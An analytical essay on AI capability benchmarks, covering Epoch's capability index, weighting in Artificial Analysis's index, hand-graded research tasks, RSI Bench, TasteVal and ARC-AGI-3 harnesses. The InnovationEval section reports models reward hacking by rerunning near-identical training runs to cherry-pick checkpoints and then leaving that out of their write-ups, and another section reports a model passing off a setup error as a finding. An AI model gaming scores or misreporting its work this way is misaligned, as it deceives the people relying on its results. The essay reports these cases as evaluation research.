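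Equal preparation raised the first component's share of the variance from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models alone. It should have weakened the general factor if that factor came mainly from developers preparing their models for many tests at once. The rankings of the models also became more similar in 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before the extra training, a model could do badly on a test because it was unfamiliar with that kind of question, and this hid part of what the models had in common.

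This is probably the best statistical evidence for a general factor. The first component correlated with the computing power used in pretraining. Among models that had only been pretrained, those that predicted ordinary text better also tended to do better on the benchmarks after preparation. This suggests that the general part of a model's performance comes largely from pretraining, while practice on a particular kind of task accounts for many of the differences from one test to another.

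The result may not extend to frontier models. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to at most 14 billion parameters, so size alone would separate many of them. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, with no long agentic tasks. The training used to prepare the models was also imperfect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the outcome of such training depends on which practice data the researchers use, and that some benchmarks have practice data that differ considerably from the test.

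### Which scores end up in the table

For any two benchmarks, few models have scores on both. Epoch required only five shared models to calculate a correlation, and with five, two unrelated tests would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. They would show −0.7 or less just as often, so although the individual correlations are unreliable, chance alone could hardly produce a high median across 105 pairs. The larger danger is that the few shared models were released years apart.

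Developers also choose which scores to publish. If a model is strong in programming and weak in law, its developer may report only the programming results. Without a law score, the index would then rate the model highly. Leaving out weak results makes models look more evenly capable, which favours a general factor. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favourable to the developer. This reduces the bias, but results are still missing for tests that nobody has run.

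Optimising a model for one benchmark can make its abilities uneven and weaken the general factor, while optimising it for every well-known benchmark can raise all the scores together, which imitates a general factor.

Ho and colleagues checked for the second problem by estimating each model's ability twice. One estimate used nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had publicly reported a score, and the other used ten on which none had. Estimated abilities were only 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with reported scores, on the paper's original scale, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that the index measures little except preparation for famous tests. But a benchmark without reported scores can still resemble the tasks in a developer's training environments, so the check does not show that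 models do equally well on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models seem to optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index overrates those models.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. A test on which all models score the same cannot rank them, so test makers look for tasks on which current models differ, and Epoch prefers benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. A new test may look broken if it ranks models in an unusual order. This probably favours tests that agree with one another, and so a general factor. Burnham suspects, however, that tests on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would counteract this to some extent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own single factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

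Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, almost the same as the original 0.55, so no small group of benchmarks drives the trend. But every random set came from the same collection, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning and includes only one test of creative writing. The general factor therefore mostly reflects performance on checkable work. It doesn't show whether the same models have good judgement about an unclear research problem, where METR found them much weaker.

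### A scale fixed by assumption

The gaps between models on the index depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. Gregory Lewis makes this criticism in detail in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. On any benchmark, the curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Another curve would space the models differently, and the candidates fit the data almost equally well. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve.

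Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis doubts that the scale can support this. By the original estimates, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, but many people found the later step less impressive. Epoch suggested that sparse data on the older models might explain this. Its staff say in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that the index left out models from before 2023 at launch for the same reason. Lewis's explanation is that the spacing was only ever a product of the assumptions.

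Changing the curve stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others but leaves the order of the models much the same, so this objection does not count for or against a general factor. The objection does make it risky to use the index to measure how much a new training method has added.

Lewis's other worry matters more for reinforcement learning. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as reasoning models arrived. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the mix of tests shifted towards skills the new models had practised, the index would record an improvement in those skills as a jump in general capability.

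Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks might be better at separating models. The idea does fit the earlier finding that progress did not speed up on WeirdML, because new tests cannot change the mix of tasks in a single benchmark. If Lewis is right, some of the apparent gain in general ability since then is in mathematics, programming and similar reasoning, where developers had concentrated their training.

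## Strengths and weaknesses that one score hides

Two models can have nearly the same index score and be good at different things. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Fable was ahead on Epoch's software benchmarks, so the general score alone might have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model for programming.

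### A separate score for each subject

Epoch also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the first two, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability using only its scores in that subject. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Because the general score already includes the mathematics benchmarks, the model's level in everything else is probably a little below 155.

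These indices cannot show whether models are improving faster at mathematics or at software, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 in both subjects.

Choosing other reference points would not help, because the slopes come from the general index. Suppose that mathematical ability rises twice as fast as general ability, *C*. A mathematics benchmark with a slope of 0.1 would then produce the scores on the left of this equation:

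$$\sigma\big(0.1\,(2C - D)\big) = \sigma\big(0.2\,(C - D/2)\big)$$

The right-hand side describes the same scores using general ability and a slope of 0.2, which is how the general index would fit the benchmark. The mathematics index would then rise only as fast as the general one, and the faster progress in mathematics would appear as a steeper slope instead. The indices can still show a sudden jump in one subject, or a family of models that goes from doing worse than expected in a subject to doing better than expected.

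The scores also hide any weakness that all models share. If every developer trained models on mathematics and code but neglected legal judgement, tests of legal judgement would count as difficult, and no model would stand out as bad at them. A model with similar scores in every subject therefore has strengths and weaknesses typical of current models, and may not be equally capable at everything.

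The subject scores can also be rough, since Epoch requires only two benchmarks. It estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly sampling the model's results at random, allowing the same result to appear more than once. With two benchmarks, a quarter of the samples contain only the first and a quarter contain only the second. The 90% range is therefore at least as wide as the gap between the scores the model would get from each benchmark alone.

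Epoch had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general collection contained almost none. A model could become much better at finding security holes with no direct effect on its general score.

### The profiles of Claude and GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compared Claude models' subject scores with their general scores. The models did better on software than their general scores predicted and worse on mathematics. The software advantage had lasted through most generations. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. This pattern resembles the "Claudiness" that Burnham found, though the two analyses use overlapping data.

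GPT-6 Astra has roughly the opposite profile. Its mathematics score of 170 set a record and was four points above its general score, while its software score of 164 was two points below. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software, three points ahead of Astra. With that lead, Fable would score about 7.5 percentage points higher than Astra on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty close to both models' abilities.

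Astra's scores in mathematics and software are six points apart. Its general score is 16 points above that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released 13 months earlier. At that rate, six points is about five months of progress. The gap matters to someone choosing between the two models, but it is small compared with how much models have improved overall on Epoch's benchmarks.

Which model leads also depends on which software tests one uses, because a score for "coding" averages several skills, and one can improve while another gets worse. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a report from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the two models tied at 62 on an index of coding agents. Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long jobs at the command line, but Fable was ahead on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra also did worse than its predecessor,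 GPT-5.6 Sol, on the coding test DeepSWE, with 68% against 72%.

### Do the profiles come from training?

In most of the controlled experiments, a model improved most at the subject it was trained on, so Claude's strength in software plausibly comes from Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Burnham relies on the same idea when he treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish how they divided their training between subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying what each contributed. It also calls Astra state-of-the-art in software engineering, so a score of 164 is weak evidence that OpenAI treated software as a low priority.

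Other causes are possible. One company's pretraining data may contain more or better code. The models may reason for different lengths of time, or run inside software that suits some tests better than others. A company may also have started training for programming because its models were already good at it and had attracted programmers as customers.

Claude's narrowing mathematics gap is ambiguous for the same reasons. Anthropic may have added more mathematics practice, or better training in other subjects may have carried over to mathematics. The scores fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for general ability. A developer could find out by training copies of one base model on different mixtures of tasks and comparing their profiles, as Hu and colleagues did with a very small model.

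### Four abilities instead of one

Epoch's subject scores use categories that people chose in advance. In September 2026, researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead derived categories from the scores. They extended Epoch's method from one ability to four and included people as well as models, with the people in nine tiers from the average person to committees of experts.

A single ability score cannot account for the results of both people and AI models. In Epoch's equation, the more able of two test-takers has the higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, whereas many models do the opposite.

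In the lab's method, each test-taker *m* has an ability $\theta_{mk}$ on each of four axes, and each benchmark *b* gives each axis a positive weight $a_{bk}$. In its usual form, a model of this kind predicts

$$\text{score}(m,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ is the expected score from guessing. On an exam with four options per question, $g_b$ is 0.25, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty should score 62.5%. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. That is questionable for long agentic jobs, where a model that loses track of the task gains little from excellent knowledge. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

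They named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most. The comparisons below are from late August 2026.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human tier |
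| Agentic capability | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) | below people, but the newest models did not take these tests |

The models' lead in science is less impressive than it looks. The best model scored 80.9% on the WMDP chemistry questions, while people with a doctorate in the field scored 43.3%. But every model since 2023 has outscored every human tier on this measure, including models that nobody would have trusted to run a laboratory. The researchers say these tests mostly reward broad recall across a whole field.

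The last row contains almost no information about current models. The eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. Newer models' positions on the axis come from the method's assumptions.

The result for fluid intelligence may already be out of date. GPT-6 Astra appeared days after the analysis. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, with software OpenAI had adapted to it, and 62.7% with the standard software.

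### How much the four axes depend on assumptions

Only 6% of the lab's table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, different sets of abilities can explain the results equally well. Suppose a model has 6 units of one ability and 2 of another, and a benchmark score is three times the first plus the second, which is 20. If we replace the second ability with the sum of the two, which is 8, then twice the first plus this sum is also 20. If every benchmark relied at least as much on the first ability as on the second, we could not tell from the scores which description was right.

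At first, repeated runs of the calculation split between two sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still disagreed. The second was that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before, especially after a long gap. With both assumptions, the runs agreed on one set of four axes, but they split again when the researchers tried three.

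Even in the final version, four of the ten runs fitted the scores as well as the other six but placed the human tiers, on average, 2.71 units lower on agentic capability and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence. In the six runs, the best models had probably passed the average person at fluid intelligence, and would pass a committee of experts at agentic work by mid-2027 if the trend continued. In the other four, the best models were still below the average person at fluid intelligence but were about to pass every human tier at agentic work. The estimates for the leading models hardly differed between the two groups, while those for humans did, at least partly because few people have taken agentic tests.

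The evidence that models and people differ on more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these four in particular. The researchers measured how well each version predicted scores left out of the calculation. On this measure, the final model beat the version with a single ability by about 1,000, but beat the version with four abilities and no added assumptions by only about 107. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing more abilities. Some of it must come from including people, whom a single ability describes badly, so it does not show that today's leading models differ from one another in four distinct ways.

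The separate agentic axis does not by itself show that agentic competence is a specialised skill, because the two axes may partly separate new models from old ones. Agentic benchmarks are mostly recent, and hardly anyone now runs the older question-answering ones. Results from a set of models all tested on both kinds of benchmark would be more informative.

### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

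Both of Epoch's methods estimate ability from whatever scores are available. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index more simply, by running a fixed set of tests on every model and taking a weighted average. It publishes the weights for version 5.0.1, from November 2026, in its methodology.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | multi-week business projects | 15% |
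| | AutomationBench-AA | office workflows across several applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench | command-line jobs | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific command-line jobs | 15% |
| | CritPt | research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
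| | HLE-Diamond | difficult questions from many subjects | 10% |

By early December the firm had moved to version 5.0.2, with a newer edition of Terminal-Bench.

The index weights its four categories equally, but 60% of the total comes from tests that require the model to work as an agent: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and the two terminal tests. If training taught a model only better working habits, its scores could rise in three of the four categories, which would look like a broad gain in intelligence even though the model knew no more science than before.

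The index has no test devoted to mathematics. The firm dropped AIME, its mathematics competition test, in January 2026. Mathematics, Astra's greatest strength on Epoch's measure, therefore counts only indirectly, through physics problems and the mathematical questions in HLE-Diamond. This may help explain why Astra led Epoch's general index in September but only tied with Fable on this one.

### Three rankings in one week

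The choice of tests had an unusually visible effect on model rankings in September 2026. On 3 September, Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as placing Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61, five points behind Fable 5.1. The next day, after replacing some of the tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra four points ahead of Sol and second to Fable. After another update, on 9 September, Astra and Fable tied at 53, six points ahead of Sol. The models were the same throughout, and the scores changed mainly because of the new tests and weights, along with some corrections to the grading.

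Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for the changes. Models were scoring close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so it could no longer separate them. The firm also raised to 45% the share of the index that uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the tests. Even so, Astra's lead over its predecessor grew from zero to six points in six days.

The published scores show that about two thirds of Astra's six-point lead over Sol came from parts of the index with a combined weight of 15%. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%, which added about two points at a weight of 5%. Astra also scored 19.2 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which added 1.9 points at a weight of 10%. But it did slightly worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of work from 44 occupations, possibly because it stopped sooner, taking 24 turns per task compared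 with Sol's 45. The firm has since removed that test from the index.

### How the weights decide the winner

This can change which model leads. For example, model A might score 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, while model B scores 65 and 78.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Equal weights | Coding counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | **73.3** |
| Model B | 65 | 78 | **71.5** | 69.3 |

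Model B leads if the subjects count equally, and model A leads if coding counts twice as much. If coding has a share *w* of the total, A leads when

$$80w + 60(1-w) > 65w + 78(1-w)$$

which means that *w* must be above 18/33, or about 54.5%. Moving from an even split to 55% coding is enough to reverse the order. Nothing about the models tells us which weights are right. That depends on what somebody wants to use them for.

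The totals also hide how uneven a single model's scores are. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, the average of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. If knowledge work counted double, the total would be 29.0, and if science did, it would be 23.4. The science tests may be harder than the others, so these scores don't show that the model is three times as good at knowledge work as at science. We would have to compare its profile with those of other models to see whether it is unusual.

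A test's influence on the index depends on how its results are scaled as well as on its official weight. AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based largely on comparisons between models' work. The firm converts this rating into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 90 Elo points, about Astra's lead over Sol, therefore adds roughly 0.7 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add about 1.4 points, with no change in the official weight.

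More specialised indices only partly avoid the problem. Artificial Analysis now publishes separate indices for finance, law, medicine and several other fields, but they reuse many of the same tests. AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks come from business departments such as sales and customer support, is included in both the law and medicine indices. A model may therefore rank well in both fields partly because it is good at operating office software.

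Epoch's collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which gives those subjects more influence on the ECI even though Epoch does not set weights by hand. The ECI also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out benchmarks that rank models with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, which compares the websites that models build. Such comparisons are a common way to grade work that has no single right answer, so leaving them out tilts the index further towards tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks developers can most easily use for training.

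## Models with equal index scores given real research work

Epoch AI's staff do a lot of work that no program can check, such as deciding which experiment to run or what a chart should show. In autumn 2026 Epoch gave some of this work to AI models and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82% when measured against the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, the ECI.

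### The tasks and the standard

In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

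The graders used a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right, and the score is the share of those items the model's work satisfies. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a model that scores 65% has still failed the task, because Epoch would reject or revise work of that quality from an employee.

A model can improve a lot on such a rubric without producing anything usable. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a model satisfies each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, it would satisfy all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts, and at 82% about once in 53. To satisfy all 20 in half its attempts, it would need almost 97% per item.

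In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

"None on any task" slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch drops tasks that models can already do. It removed a basic chart-making task after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

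### The same index score, different work

The table combines the two rounds with these models' ECI scores, which come from Mantell and Stewart and from a later piece in *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026).

| Model | Round | ECI | Average on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | close to 174 | 65% |
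| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the index but did no better on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's gained eight points on the index and 17 percentage points on Epoch's tasks. Epoch may have changed some tasks or graded more strictly in November, so OpenAI's lack of improvement there is less certain than the gap between the two November models.

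### A pilot experiment with a faulty setup

In one of the October research tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment evaluating other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The mistake would have ruined the study. If a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly without the limit, and the limit cut off 22% of its runs at random, it would score only about 62%. Models that reason at greater length would lose the most, so the experiment could have ranked the models in the wrong order. Astra could run an experiment and count the results, but it did not check whether such an odd result was real. Somebody who looked at a few of the blank answers would probably have found the cause quickly, raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

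The graphic design work had a similar weakness. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its own style, but the model produced a chart so cluttered that the main point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier, informal trial from February, in which the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article about a forecasting survey. The draft explained why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, but gave no evidence for this. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

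### Faults that kept recurring

Hong found several faults across the research tasks in November. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference may help explain why the models rely on their first attempts, since a model that cannot identify what makes someone else's version better is less likely to revise its own. It also weakens model-graded evidence, including Anthropic's comparison of next steps in research.

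These faults differ from the ones that practice on office tasks seemed to correct. Surge AI's trained model learned to run tests and compare its files with other data, which catches a missing row or a broken function. Such checks would not detect a cluttered chart or a dull main finding.

### Reasons for caution about the test

The test has only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the true gap could plausibly be between 2 and 32 points.

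Epoch is also a single employer, and its standard combines research quality with a house style that another employer might not care about. The graders may have known which work came from a model, and this could have made them harsher. That bias would lower all the models' scores, so it cannot easily explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, unless the graders liked Claude's style.

The models also worked under harder conditions than employees do. Ho says he usually gets lots of helpful comments on his drafts, whereas the models in the October round had to meet the standard alone and on the first try. A new employee's score under the same rules would be a useful comparison.

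Other tests of professional work rank the models differently. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they consider it bad at software engineering. Fable's lead at Epoch may therefore be due as much to the kind of work Epoch does as to the two models' abilities.

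The gap between benchmark scores and acceptable work also appears outside Epoch's findings, but it is shrinking. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier models did.

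### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch's InnovationEval gives a model one long research project instead of several short tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The models had to invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs).

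Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and for only some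 of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Long practice at raising scores could plausibly teach a model to do this, although they say it is unclear how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

Further tests count against the view that the models can carry out research but lack ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and showed signs of remembering its details, yet neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also failed to match the results when Epoch gave it the paper. These tests cover only one innovation, and another paper might have been easier or harder to match.

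### Forty-five research problems with a score

RSI Bench, from the data company Scale AI, covers more ground with shorter tasks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, from choosing training data to making models run faster. About 60 researchers contributed to them. Each task provides a working baseline to improve on, and a budget of up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. The agent can check its progress as often as it likes, but the final score comes from a hidden test. If *b* is the baseline's result, *s* the agent's and *t* the best result possible in theory, the score is

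$$100 \times \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that solves 74% has closed 63/89 of the gap and scores 71.

Scale tested 13 models, giving each three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. Yi and Gosai say the agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts, which is close to what Epoch found.

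The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because they measure progress towards a theoretical best that may be unreachable. For some tasks that best is a loss of zero, which for text would mean predicting every word with certainty. GPT-4o's base model had a loss of about 0.90 on OpenAI's code, and closing 6.2% of the gap to zero would have lowered it to about 0.84. At the pace OpenAI's base models improved before February 2026, that reduction would have taken about two and a half years. A result of 6.2% is therefore not necessarily poor, although the benchmark's small pretraining tasks may well be easier to improve on than a frontier model.

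Scale also accepts only tasks that are still hard for frontier models, which keeps the scores low. The benchmark has no scores from human researchers given the same budget, so it is better for comparing models than for judging whether they are good enough.

### Better than experts at choosing experiments

One test includes human researchers, and a model beat them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested designed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. At least two experts, from a total of 24, attempted each of the eight research problems, and the best attempt on each was used as the human comparison.

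Sherburn measures how much computing a researcher needs to match an expert's score. A researcher who needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

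A multiplier can make a small lead look large. If every doubling of computing power added five points to the score, a multiplier of 2.3 would add only about six points. Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

Even so, the TasteVal result is strong evidence that models have some research judgement. It probably differs from Epoch's result because the models had to judge different things. In TasteVal, somebody else had chosen the problem, and a score showed whether an experiment had helped. Epoch's staff also have to decide which findings are worth a reader's attention, and they have no score to check those decisions against.

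### Narrow skill or not enough ability?

We would expect models with only narrow skills to do well on work like their training tasks and fail almost completely at everything else. The models did do better at Epoch's coding and data analysis than at its more open-ended tasks. But their average of 82% on a rubric covering such varied work is far from complete failure, and Opus 5.5 chose better experiments than the experts did. No model produced an acceptable result on Epoch's tasks, but this does not imply narrowness, since a model with broad ability would also fail nearly every task until it could satisfy almost every rubric item.

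The results also don't fit well with the explanation that the models have a single general ability that is still slightly too low. Two models with equal general ability should do about equally well at Epoch's work, but these two were 17 points apart. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher than its predecessor on RSI Bench (29.7 to 24.9), while its average at Epoch stayed at 65%. These tests are small and the comparison is rough, but the results are what we would expect if OpenAI had improved its model mainly at work that comes with a score.

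*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) suggests an answer between the two extremes. Mollick, who had early access to the model, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors. This view fits the tests better than either extreme does. The models have broad ability but are particularly weak at judging their own work without an outside check.

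Training on checkable tasks could produce this weakness, because a program always decides whether an attempt was good and the model never has to. This kind of judgement could also be harder to learn by any training method. None of these tests varied the training, so they cannot separate the two explanations. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's rise from 65% to 82% between them suggests that the weakness can be reduced.

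## Frontier models on unfamiliar tasks

Writing research reports and making charts are familiar kinds of work, though no model did them well enough for Epoch. Another way to test for general ability is to give a model a task it has probably never practised, where it must learn the rules as it goes or do a job that normally needs a purpose-built system. Since September 2026, frontier models have done surprisingly well at several such tasks: puzzle games without instructions, protein design, robot control and an obscure board game. These results are probably the best evidence that the models' ability is broad, but the strength of that evidence depends on how far each task was from the model's training, which outsiders can rarely find out.

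### Games with no instructions

According to the blogger ddxgz, ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, some public and the rest partly or wholly secret. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but is not told what the actions do or what counts as winning. After each move, a model receives only a text version of the grid and the number of the level it has reached.

The player therefore has to experiment. In one game, clicking on certain cells extends, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms. A good player tries each control, notes what changes, guesses the goal, plans a series of moves, and revises the guess if something unexpected happens. The games rely only on very basic ideas, so extensive knowledge of chemistry or law doesn't help.

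When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The 99.9% that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra in September came from OpenAI's own harness rather than the official one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once that record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness keeps the reasoning and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

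ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games with both kinds of harness at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

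With the memory features, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Even with no reasoning, the score was 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. That setting presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the difference must come from how the two harnesses handle the record of earlier moves.

The 99.9% figure is the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn unstated rules, because the memory features contain no information about the games and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It is misleading as a measure of progress, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists it beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the standard harness. The improvement on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. On the public games, the better harness had raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

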